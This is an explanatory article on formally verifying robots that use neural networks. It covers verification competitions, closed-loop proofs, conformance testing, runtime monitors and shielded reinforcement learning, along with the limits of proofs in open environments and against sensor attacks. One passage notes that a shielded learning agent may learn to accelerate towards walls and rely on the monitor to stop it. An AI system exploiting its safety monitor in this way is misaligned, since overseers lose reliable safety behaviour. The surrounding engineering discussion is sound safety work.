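The contract for the braking robot's sensor limits the error in each distance reading to 0.1 metres. An engineer can measure such a limit for a laser scanner, but many robots use a neural network to estimate distances from camera images. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, often millions of them, come from training on examples.

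The usual method fails for learned components for two reasons. Nobody can write a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian", so there is no specification to check the network against. The network's rules also can't be read the way Fisher proposed reading an agent's reasons, because its constants don't correspond to reasons. Only 31 of the 181 papers in the survey by Azaiez and colleagues applied a formal method to a learned component.

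Engineers therefore often verify a narrower property called local robustness. They take an image that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same label after any small change to it. A common test image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. If each number may stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, the image has 3³⁰⁷² variants, a number with 1,466 digits. A proof covers all of these variants, but each new image needs its own label and proof.

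### Follow a set of inputs through the layers

Each neuron in a typical network adds up its inputs with different weights and replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose a network with two such neurons decides how hard the braking robot brakes, from 0 for no braking to 1 for full braking, given the distance reading d:

h₁ = max(0, 3 − d), h₂ = max(0, 2 − d), brake = h₁ − h₂.

The requirement is at least half braking at every distance from 0 to 2.5 metres. A verifier can check it in three steps:

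1. **Propagate the range.** Over these distances, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 2. The output therefore lies between 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and 3 − 0 = 3. This is an over-approximation, because −1.5 would need a distance of 2.5 metres for h₁ and 0 for h₂ at the same time. It doesn't settle the question.
2. **Split into cases.** The second neuron switches off at 2 metres. Below that, the output is (3 − d) − (2 − d) = 1. From 2 to 2.5 metres, h₂ is zero and the output is 3 − d, which lies between 0.5 and 1.
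3. **Return an answer.** Both cases meet the requirement, so it is proved. If the requirement were a braking strength of 0.8, the verifier would return d = 2.5 as a counterexample, since the network brakes there with a strength of only 0.5.

In the second step, the two d's cancel only because the verifier keeps each neuron's formula as well as its range. Practical tools similarly keep linear upper and lower bounds for each neuron. If n neurons can each be on or off within the input range, there may be 2ⁿ cases, so the tools split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. They examine many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

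### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks made this field well known. Each network advises an aircraft which way to turn and has five inputs and 300 neurons. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked the networks with a program called Reluplex. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that three tools now solve all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved many of them in about two seconds. Part of the speedup comes from newer hardware.

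The competition had 24 regular sets of problems, compared with the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report for the year before. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, including these:

| Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
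| Photographs, network with 138 million constants | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, slightly moved camera | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small version of the YOLO object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers with two or three layers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The second row shows that verifiers can sometimes handle large networks, although some of these problems allow only a single pixel to change. The camera problems are closest to robotics, but the camera in them typically moves only a hundredth of a millimetre or turns a four-thousandth of a degree, which is less than a robot's camera moves whenever a wheel crosses a floor tile.

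The traffic-sign networks show that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. On German signs, two of the three networks were more than 95% accurate and the third about 82%, yet no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one wrong answer or a counterexample that failed the organisers' check, though α,β-CROWN did so only once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no such errors, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. But the organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The designers of that set had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed.

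In a set of 50 problems labelled as adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so at least one problem received both a proof and a counterexample, probably because of rounding. The rules gave full points for a counterexample that satisfied the output conditions only to within 0.0001, and they did not count a contradictory proof as wrong. An engineer who needs a proof for a real robot should therefore require a margin much larger than 0.0001.

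### Combine the network with the physics

Checking a network on its own can be too strict or too lenient, because safety depends on how the robot moves. At 2 metres per second, the safe-distance rule requires full braking from 2.41 metres, but the two-neuron network brakes there at a strength of only 0.59. Suppose full braking is 1 metre per second squared, and the robot starts at least 3 metres from a fixed obstacle and doesn't accelerate. It has v²/2 = 2 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram. Between 3 and 2 metres, the brake averages half strength and absorbs 0.5 joules per kilogram. Full braking absorbs the other 1.5 over the next 1.5 metres, so the robot still stops half a metre short of the obstacle.

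If the network gets a new reading only every tenth of a second, the robot may be up to 0.2 metres closer than the last reading indicates. The brake can then absorb less energy, but at least 2.3 joules, and the robot still stops at least 0.3 metres short. The network therefore breaks the earlier rule but never causes a crash from these starting conditions.

For harder equations, reachability analysis tools alternate between enclosing the commands the network can give for the current set of states and enclosing the motion those commands can produce before the next decision. If the tool keeps only a range of commands, it loses the information that a robot further away brakes less, and the enclosure grows with every step. CROWN-Reach, a tool based on α,β-CROWN, reduces this loss by combining formulas for the network's output with formulas for the motion.

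ARCH-COMP also has a category for neural controllers. Its *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and 12 problems, the same ones as the year before. The controllers are small; the one for a car-following problem, for example, has five layers of 20 neurons. One tool, immrax, treats every controller as reacting continuously instead of at intervals, so its results apply to a slightly different system.

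In the car-following problem, the lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead at about 32 metres per second and suddenly brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The car behind travels at about 30 metres per second. For 5 seconds, it must keep a gap of 10 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres in total. We can work out by hand that a controller that did nothing would pass, since the gap after 5 seconds would still be about 68 metres, though two seconds later it would be too small. So a proof for this problem would show that a network doesn't accelerate hard towards a braking car, but not that it responds to the braking.

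Some guarantees have no time limit. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, a network has learned an invariant for a control task, and the verifier checks the invariant for every state in a bounded region. The network being checked includes the physics and the controller. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

Another set of 80 problems concerns the stability of a small flying robot with four rotors. Two tools solved all of them, while no other solved more than nine. In these problems, a small neural network approximates the equations for the robot's physics, so a proof applies to those equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

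### Assume a limit on the camera's error

The designer of the perception network can use a closed-loop proof to work out how accurate the network has to be. If the camera overestimates the distance by up to e metres, the robot brakes later and can absorb only 2.3 − e joules before contact. It needs to absorb 2 joules, so the proof holds for any e below 0.3 metres. Underestimates only make the robot brake sooner. The proof then assumes that the camera never overestimates the distance by 0.3 metres or more, without describing what an obstacle looks like.

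The evidence for that assumption usually comes from tests. If 1,000 representative test images produce no error that large, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At ten images per second, that rate could still mean a bad reading about every 33 seconds. One bad reading may not cause a crash, but it violates the assumption, so the proof no longer applies to that drive.

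Engineers can also verify parts of the perception network and leave other questions to simulation. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater robot that follows pipes and cables using sonar. Researchers verified the networks that divide its sonar images into regions, along with parts of the closed loop, and used simulation to validate the model.

### Replace the camera with a table of probabilities

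When perception errors sometimes exceed any useful limit, an engineer can use error rates instead. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for an experimental system that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. They ran the perception network on a representative set of images and recorded how often it confused one position with another. They then replaced the camera and network in their model with these probabilities, which made the model small enough for formal probabilistic analysis.

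Such a result depends on whether the images represent the taxiway where the aircraft will drive and on how errors in successive images are related. Suppose the braking robot's network detects an obstacle in 90% of test images, and the robot takes five images before it has to brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if the network misses one person in ten because of dark clothing, it may miss that person in all five images, which would make the chance 1 in 10. The test detection rate is 90% in both cases, so the table needs separate entries for lasting conditions such as clothing, rain or glare.

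### Generate the images

Sydney Katz and colleagues (2022) studied aircraft taxiing in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained a neural network to generate the camera image for a given position and heading. Two further inputs, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings. They connected this generator to the controller to form a single network that existing tools could analyse, with four inputs instead of one for every pixel.

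Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre, for every image the generator can produce. The guarantee doesn't cover real images that the generator can't produce, such as one with an unfamiliar shadow across the centreline, so they also measured how well the generated images cover the real ones. The usefulness of the proof depends on that measurement, which is a test result.

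Researchers at Stony Brook University later made the combined network easier to analyse by approximating it with linear formulas, each with an error margin and valid for one range of inputs. Ladner and colleagues include 60 of these approximations among their problems. Nine tools solved all 60, proving that 59 margins are large enough and finding that one is too small. This supports replacing the network with the formulas in a closed-loop proof once the faulty margin is widened, but it doesn't improve the generator.

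A similar set of problems is closer to the braking robot. One network generates an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay close to the chosen distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 problems, found counterexamples to 12 and left one unsolved. In each counterexample, the estimate is too far from the chosen distance, but the generated image may be wrong, so a person has to check it before attributing the error to the second network.

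### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "go to the red area", and produces the robot's actions. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) consider such models far too large for existing verifiers. Their system, FEARL, leaves the large model unverified and has a small network choose the actions instead. The small network has two layers of 32 neurons. It receives a short list of numbers from the large model, each between −1 and 1, along with readings from safety sensors, such as 11 laser distances.

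The safety rules forbid certain actions for certain sensor readings. A rule might forbid driving forward when the laser shows an obstacle just ahead. The small network has to obey the rules for every list of numbers the large model could send, so a misunderstood instruction or a hallucinated object can't lead to a forbidden action. But the rules can cover only what the safety sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of keeping a glass cup away from the edge of a table, which can't be expressed as a rule about laser distances.

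For part of the possible inputs, a program certifies that the small network obeys the rules. Elsewhere, a runtime monitor checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. All the tasks in this table are simulated navigation:

| Task | Share of inputs certified | Success without → with monitor | Violations without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% |
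| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% |

The second column reports a formal check, and the other two report measured rates. Corsi and colleagues call the loss of performance small, but the vision-language-action model's success rate fell by 12 percentage points even though the monitor changed only about 1% of its actions.

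The certificate is also weaker than an ordinary proof. It aims for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs break a rule. The 0.5% refers to the volume of possible inputs, but a robot spends most of its time in a small part of that volume. Corsi and colleagues therefore multiply the 0.5% by the certified share and by a factor for how concentrated the robot's visits are. If the robot visits some inputs 20 times as often as it would with evenly spread visits, the limit for the vision-language-action model becomes 0.5% × 0.912 × 20, or about 9%. With 27 inputs, the real concentration is probably much higher, and the limit could exceed 100%, in which case it would be useless.

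A physical robot then ran a version of the indoor system. It used a language prompt and the laser but not the overhead image from the simulation, so this did not test the vision-language-action model. The certification used 100 sample points instead of 3,500, with a reported confidence of 97.6% for the same 0.5% limit. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the sample size if a region passes whenever all 100 random points in it are safe, because a region that is 0.5% unsafe would then pass 61% of the time.

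With the monitor on, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs (61.1%) and never collided. With the monitor off, it succeeded equally often but collided in 5 of 18 runs (27.8%). If the monitor made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 44 chance that all five collisions happened without it, so this is fairly good evidence that the monitor helps. It is much weaker evidence that the robot is safe, because a robot that collides in 15% of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 18 without a collision.

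## Check the real robot against its model

A safety proof applies to a physical robot only while the robot behaves as its model allows. This agreement between measured and modelled behaviour is called conformance. Engineers can test it before deployment by comparing recorded runs with the model, and a runtime monitor can keep testing it during operation.

### Widen the model until it contains the recordings

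Suppose the braking robot's model allows any constant deceleration between 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second squared. An engineer brakes from 2 metres per second and measures the speed half a second later. According to the model, it should be between 1.4 and 1.5. A reading of 1.46 fits, but a reading of 1.53 implies a deceleration of only 0.94. The engineer therefore lowers the model's minimum deceleration to 0.94, and the safe distance at 2 metres per second rises from 2.41 to 2.55 metres. The proof doesn't change, because it holds for any positive b.

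Reachset conformance requires the measured output to lie inside the model's reachable set at every moment of every recorded run. A real robot has several sources of error, so a program sets a bound on each. It searches for the smallest bounds that cover all the data, because wider bounds would add spurious collisions.

*Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) compares models of a six-joint Schunk arm with 33 minutes and 20 seconds of its recorded motion, sampled every 4 milliseconds. Each sample starts a new test case. This gives 497,880 test cases per joint, but they overlap so heavily that they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases. For the first joint, the simplest model had to allow for unexplained accelerations of up to 2.2 radians per second squared. Including the communication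 delay and the software that estimates the joint's speed reduced this to 0.76.

This difference mattered when they used the models to design new controllers. For the first joint, the simplest model led to a position gain 25 times the original, and gains like this made the real arm unstable. The model had covered all the recorded motions, but the arm had made those motions under a gentler controller. Liu and colleagues therefore run each new controller on the arm, check whether the model covers the new data, and refit the model if it doesn't. With the most detailed model, the first new controller passed this check.

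A model fitted to a few recorded runs can also cover conditions that were not recorded. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024), a three-joint robot hit a wooden board. A model fitted to ten runs at 0.1 and 0.2 metres per second also covered 15 new runs at speeds in between. It did not cover runs at 0.25 metres per second, because the harder impact tilted the robot's mounting. Adding one run at that speed fixed the problem, but the allowance for error in the contact force grew from about 154 to 240 newtons in either direction. The larger allowance makes it harder to prove that the force stays below a limit, such as the 300 newtons in the paper's example.

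### What the recordings can promise

Since nobody can record every run, engineers also need to know how likely the fitted model is to cover a new one. Suppose they record 99 stops and set b to the weakest braking among them. If the next stop takes place under the same conditions, it is as likely as any of the others to be the weakest of the 100. So the chance that it falls below the bound is 1 in 100. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, prove a more general result. With k adjustable bounds and n independent runs, the average chance of covering a new run is at least

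1 − k/(n + 1).

Lützow and colleagues tested this on recordings from a KUKA KR300 industrial robot. With 7 bounds and 200 half-second windows, the formula guarantees about 97% coverage, and the model covered about 98% of new windows. All the windows came from the same 34 recorded motions, so the result doesn't extend to a new task. They also state that the guarantee doesn't hold under changed operating conditions, so 99 stops on a dry floor don't show how a robot will stop on a wet one.

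A model can also cover every moment of a run without producing the run as a whole. If the robot's brake has a constant but unknown strength, reachset conformance would still accept a stop that matches a weak brake at first and a strong one later. Trace conformance is stricter because it requires a single behaviour of the model to match the entire run. On a simulated pendulum, models fitted for reachset conformance covered 99% of new runs moment by moment but reproduced none of them as a whole. Reachset conformance is enough for "always (d > 0)", but temporal formulas about the order of events generally need trace conformance.

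### The proof holds and the robot crashes

The braking robot is driving at 2 metres per second with just over 2.41 metres of free floor. The proved rule allows it to accelerate, so it does for a tenth of a second. It then brakes from 2.1 metres per second with about 2.2 metres left, which would be just enough if b were 1. But the floor is wet and b is only 0.5, so the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.5 metres per second, with half of its kinetic energy left.

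The proof is still correct. With b = 0.5, the same formula gives a safe distance of 4.62 metres. The mistake is the environment assumption that the brake always delivers at least 1.

A measurement of speed during braking would have revealed this. Suppose the robot measures its speed over the ground ten times a second, to within 0.02 metres per second. In two intervals, the speed should fall by at least 0.2, but on the wet floor it falls by 0.1. Sensor errors can explain at most 0.04 of the difference, so the robot can be sure that something is wrong within 0.2 seconds. Whether this helps depends on when it brakes:

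| When the robot brakes | Situation once the result is known | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| In a test on a wet floor, before it enters service | The engineer can still change the rule | It keeps 4.62 m and stops in time |
| As soon as it sees the obstacle, 5 m away | 4.61 m left at 1.9 m/s, and it needs 3.61 m | It keeps braking and stops 1 m short |
| When the original rule requires it | 1.8 m left at 2 m/s, and it needs 4 m | It crashes |

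The sensor has to measure motion over the ground, because locked wheels would give a speed of zero while the robot slides. Braking early tests only the floor under the wheels. If the wet patch starts 2 metres before the obstacle, the robot finds a dry floor at 5 metres and still crashes. To prevent that, it needs a sensor that detects water ahead or a rule that assumes b = 0.5 everywhere.

### Turn the proof into a test on sensor readings

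ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives such tests from the proved model, so that nobody has to invent them. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes the construction. For the braking robot, it works like this:

1. **Take a single pass through the loop.** The safety proof covers any number of passes, so if every pair of consecutive readings fits one pass, the whole drive fits the model.
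2. **Write the question as a formula.** Let d and v be the previous readings and d⁺ and v⁺ the new ones. The formula ⟨pass⟩(d = d⁺ and v = v⁺) is true if at least one run of the pass leads from the old readings to the new ones.
3. **Remove the program.** The prover applies its rules until only arithmetic remains. If the brake delivers at least 1 and t seconds have gone by, the conditions that matter for safety are v⁺ ≤ v − t and d⁺ ≥ d − vt + t²/2. The time t must also be at most T, so a late reading fails the test.
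4. **Insert the readings.** On the wet floor, the speed falls from 2.10 to 2.05 in a tenth of a second. The model allows at most 2.00, so the test fails.

The prover does the difficult work before the drive, and the robot only has to evaluate a few inequalities.

This test is a model monitor, because it checks whether the physical motion fits the model. A controller monitor checks each decision before the robot carries it out. For example, if the software selects acceleration at 2.3 metres, the controller monitor evaluates the condition "safe" as false.

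When a controller monitor's check fails, the robot replaces the bad decision with a fallback that the proved controller would always permit, such as braking, so the proof still applies. When a model monitor's check fails, the robot is already doing something the proof doesn't cover, so the fallback may not work. On the wet floor, braking is still the sensible response, but it is no longer proved safe.

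### Hand over early enough

A controller monitor lets a robot use a complex, unverified planner. The planner proposes an action, the monitor checks it, and a simple verified controller takes over if the check fails. This resembles Simplex, an architecture from the 1990s. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex checks the physics as well as the decisions, and adds a proof that the monitor itself is correct.

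A monitor must check whether the robot will still be able to stop at the next decision, after the worst action the monitor is about to permit. If it waits until the robot is about to lose the ability to stop, it takes over too late because it leaves out the reaction time. The original dynamic window algorithm allows crashes for the same reason.

The time the handover takes counts too. If shutting out the planner and starting the simple controller adds 0.05 seconds, the safe distance rises from 2.41 to 2.62 metres. The check itself usually takes much less time. Luckcuck and colleagues cite RoboSC, a tool that adds supervising programs to ROS and lengthens the average control cycle by 33.5 microseconds. That is an increase of about 957%, but the robot travels less than a tenth of a millimetre in the extra time.

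### Limit a controller that learns

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and gradually learns to choose those that earn a reward. Without safeguards, it may have to crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduces a shield that gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision. This guarantees safety both during and after training, however slowly the agent learns.

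Fulton and Platzer (2018) obtained the list from a proof about a hybrid system. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) summarises their method. Each action in the proved program has a condition in front of it, and the controller monitor permits an action only when its condition is true. For the braking robot at 2 metres per second, this gives:

| Distance to the obstacle | Actions the agent may choose |
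|---|---|
| More than 2.41 m | Accelerate, coast or brake |
| 2.2 to 2.41 m | Coast or brake |
| 2.0 to 2.2 m | Brake |

The proof holds whatever the agent learns within these limits. But the limits come from the dry-floor model, so on a wet floor the agent could crash while taking only permitted actions. Fulton and Platzer therefore also use a model monitor. Their agent receives quantities such as distance and speed directly, so a robot that gets them from a camera still needs a bound on the camera's errors.

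*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on this work and illustrates it with a train that can accelerate or brake. There is less evidence from physical robots. The physical trial by Corsi and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that a monitor can prevent collisions. But that monitor enforced rules about laser readings, not conditions from a proof about braking, so the trial is better evidence for limiting learned controllers in general than for this particular method.

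A shield can also hide a bad policy. An agent that isn't penalized for interventions may learn to accelerate towards walls and rely on the monitor to stop it. Engineers should therefore count the interventions and shouldn't remove the monitor just because training went well.

### Find the fault with a qualitative model

Qualitative models can detect faults without any numbers. By the guaranteed coverage theorem, every system that fits a qualitative model follows one of the behaviours the model predicts. If the observations match none of them, the model is wrong, a part has failed or a sensor is giving false readings.

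The pattern of the mismatch helps to tell these causes apart. In de Kleer and Brown's approach, each component has its own rule, so an engineer can replace the brake's rule with "exerts no force" and derive what the robot would do. For the braking robot, several faults have distinct patterns:

| Condition | Speed reading | Distance reading |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Falling | Falling, more and more slowly |
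| Brake has failed | Steady | Falling at a steady rate |
| Speed sensor is stuck | Steady | Falling, more and more slowly |
| Wheels have locked, with a sensor on the wheels | Zero | Still falling |
| Distance sensor is stuck | Falling | Steady |

The speed reading alone can't distinguish a failed brake from a stuck speed sensor, but the distance reading can. The difference matters because only the failed brake means that the robot can't stop.

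This method would miss the wet floor. Speed still falls while the brake is on, so the robot's behaviour matches the qualitative model whether b is 1 or 0.5. Because the model is valid for every brake, it can't be used to detect a weak one. Adding a numerical range for b, as Q2 does, would expose the mismatch.

Spurious predictions can also make the monitor miss real faults, whereas in a safety proof they can only cause false warnings. For a robot arm whose controller acts like a frictionless spring, QSIM without an energy constraint predicts that the swings may grow. If the real arm's swings do start to grow, the monitor matches them to this spurious branch and raises no alarm.

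Software faults require different expectations. The tool by Luckcuck and colleagues generates a monitor for each module's contract, so if the brake comes on late, engineers can tell from the logs whether the sensor, the planner or the brake controller missed its deadline. The monitors can enforce the contracts or only record violations. Recording is the safer way to start if nobody yet knows how often the monitors will raise false alarms.

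### Noise and false alarms

If speed readings are accurate to 0.02 metres per second, the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 0.04. The model requires the speed to drop by 0.1 metres per second every tenth of a second, so a monitor that compares consecutive readings has to accept a measured drop of 0.06 to avoid false alarms. On a floor where b is 0.7, the speed drops by 0.07 each time. The robot can therefore pass every test during the stop, even though it needs almost 2.9 metres to stop from 2 metres per second instead of 2 metres.

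Comparing readings 0.3 seconds apart solves this. The model requires a drop of 0.3, or 0.26 after allowing for errors, and the 0.7 floor can produce a measured drop of at most 0.25. The monitor then needs 0.3 seconds of braking to check the braking against the model, so the engineer must either allow for that time or prove safety for a weaker brake.

Even a generous tolerance won't cover every bad reading. If one speed test in 10,000 fails because of an unusually large error, a robot that runs ten tests a second may brake for no reason about every 17 minutes. Waiting for two failures in a row before braking would remove most of these false alarms, provided the errors are independent. But at 2 metres per second, the robot would travel another 0.2 metres during the extra tenth of a second, and a smear on the sensor could spoil both readings.

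Researchers have no agreed way to score this trade-off. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) notes that the usual measures, such as a monitor's computing time, don't suit monitors that have to be conservative. It also found only the beginnings of a standard set of benchmarks. A useful comparison would at least report how many dangerous actions and how many harmless ones each monitor stopped, and how much of the robot's work went undone.

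### When stopping is not safe

The braking robot has an unusually easy fallback. A drone can't switch off its motors in flight, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. For such machines, the fallback has to be a manoeuvre that ends somewhere the machine can safely stay. A drone that needs 40 seconds to land must switch to its fallback while it still has more than 40 seconds of charge and a landing place within reach, and the monitor has to check both.

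Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, use the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and halts it when radiation passes a higher one. In both modes, the controller ignores commands from the operator. The lower speed is meant to limit exposure, but at half speed the robot spends twice as long on the same stretch of floor and receives twice the dose. Once it halts, it stays where the radiation is high until somebody retrieves it. This may be acceptable for a machine in an empty building, but if a person has to go in to fetch it, the fallback puts that person in danger instead of the robot. Backing out the way it came might be better, although that would need its own proof, sensors that still work and enough charge.

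## Judge what the guarantee is worth in an open environment

The braking robot's proof covers one robot, one brake and one obstacle. A hospital corridor also contains trailing cables, glass doors, other machines and children, and nobody can list everything that may turn up there. Engineers call such an environment open, unlike a fenced factory cell, where the operator decides what comes in. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, observed that formal models of robots often omitted the environment or represented it as static and known in advance. In their June 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

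### What a model leaves out

| What is missing | Example for the braking robot |
|---|---|
| An object or process | A glass door that the laser passes through |
| People's reactions to the robot | A child who has learned that it always stops, and jumps in front of it |
| Wear | Brake pads that get thinner every month |
| A deliberate attack | Somebody sends false echoes to the laser scanner |
| A harm that nobody specified | The robot stops in front of a fire exit |

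A test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. When it detected that a collision was imminent, it suppressed braking for a second, a delay the designers had added because of false alarms.

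The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so it was more than 100 metres away when it detected her. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in less than 30 metres. The passive safety proofs by Mitsch and colleagues treat an obstacle as anything that moves at up to a given speed in any direction. A car that followed such a rule wouldn't have needed to classify her, but it would also have braked for many more harmless objects.

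A human operator in the driver's seat could have stepped in but was looking at a phone.

People can break a robot's assumptions by reacting to it. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot in Moscow broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent, who had reached for the board before the robot finished its move. An official of the Russian Chess Federation said that the boy had broken a safety rule by not waiting. In a proof, that rule would be an environment assumption, and a poor one to make about a child. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher consider the verification of human behaviour largely beyond current formal methods. People's behaviour also changes as they get used to a robot. Staff who give it plenty of room in its first week may cut across its path in its tenth, so measurements from the first week can become out of date.

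Wear is easier to handle because engineers know roughly how it progresses. If the brake loses 1% of its strength every month, b falls from 1 to about 0.89 in a year, and the safe distance at 2 metres per second rises from 2.41 to 2.69 metres. The change is too gradual to notice from one stop to the next. If b is 1.15 when the brake is new and the proof assumes only 1, the assumption holds for almost 14 months at this rate, which gives the maintenance team a deadline for servicing the brake.

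In another accident, on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is a reasonable response to many collisions, but in this one the pedestrian was under the car. A proof that the taxi always leaves the lane after a collision would have made the dragging more certain.

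The same movement can also be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. Farrell and colleagues include a case study of a drone that inspects underground mines. Its hazards include touching a wall, and the worst possible consequence is a fire or an explosion. A model that contains only distance and speed represents a light touch the same way whether or not there is gas in the tunnel.

### When somebody attacks the sensors

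In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35-mph speed limit sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85, and the car's cruise control began to accelerate. A person could still easily read the sign correctly.

Statistics from testing are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker chooses the time and place. Suppose the braking robot has two distance sensors, each wrong once in 1,000 readings. If the errors are independent, both are wrong at once only one time in a million. An attacker who can deceive both can make that happen whenever the robot is approaching someone. A laser scanner calculates distance from the delay of an echo, so a false echo that arrives 7 nanoseconds later than the real one adds about a metre to the measured distance.

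A proof can include the attacker if the engineer states a limit on what the attacker can do. Suppose a robot has three distance sensors and uses the middle reading, and an attacker controls at most one sensor. With the obstacle at 2.5 metres, the two uncompromised sensors might report 2.45 and 2.58 while the third reports 9, so the robot uses 2.58. Whatever the attacker sends, the middle reading can't be lower than both uncompromised readings or higher than both. If those two are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the middle reading is too, and the proof with the 0.1-metre error still applies.

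The guarantee now depends on the assumption that the attacker controls only one sensor. Three identical laser scanners would be a poor choice, since the same trick may work on all of them. A laser, a radar and an ultrasonic sensor would be harder to deceive together. However, the glass door could still cause a wrong laser reading without any attacker, and that would count as the one permitted fault.

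Some attacks work without false readings. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The protesters relied on the cars' safe response, which was to stay where they were. A hospital robot that always yields is similarly easy to trap, which may matter if it is carrying blood to an operating theatre.

### The qualification problem

In *Circumscription* (1980), John McCarthy explained why lists of conditions are never complete. To cross a river in a rowing boat, you need unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. You could keep adding conditions until the rule was almost impossible to use, and somebody would still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

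The rule "if the brake is on, the robot slows down" has the same weakness. It fails if the pads are missing, the floor is icy, the slope is too steep or a tractor is towing the robot. No finite list covers every way braking can fail.

People manage by assuming that nothing unusual is going on until they notice otherwise. McCarthy's method, circumscription, expresses this in logic. A later version of it would write the braking rule as

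brake on and not abnormal → speed falls by at least 1 metre per second every second.

The method then assumes that nothing is abnormal except where the known facts require it. If the robot learns that the floor is wet, and wet floors count as abnormal, it no longer concludes that it will slow down.

In ordinary proof, by contrast, adding a premise never invalidates the conclusion. A proof about the robot therefore can't remove the qualification problem. It has to assume "not abnormal", and somebody has to find evidence for that assumption.

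Engineers can shorten the list of conditions considerably by describing effects instead of causes. The assumption that speed falls by at least 1 metre per second every second covers ice, oil, worn pads, slopes and tractors, along with causes nobody has thought of. A runtime monitor can check this assumption without identifying the cause of a violation.

This works only for effects the model has a variable for. If hard braking throws a tall oxygen cylinder off the robot and onto a patient, d and v still behave exactly as assumed in the proof.

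### Do qualitative models help?

A qualitative model of the braking robot covers every positive brake strength, including those nobody has measured. But the model doesn't include pushes, so it doesn't cover what happens if a porter pushes the robot.

Suppose the modeller adds one, with a strength u that may be anything from zero upwards. The acceleration is then u − b, which can have any sign, so the model no longer supports a proof that the robot stops. To recover the proof, the modeller has to limit the push, for example by requiring u to stay below b by some fixed amount. That limit covers any push on the robot, whether from a porter, the wind or a slope. But it is an assumption about magnitude, and qualitative models are supposed to work without such assumptions.

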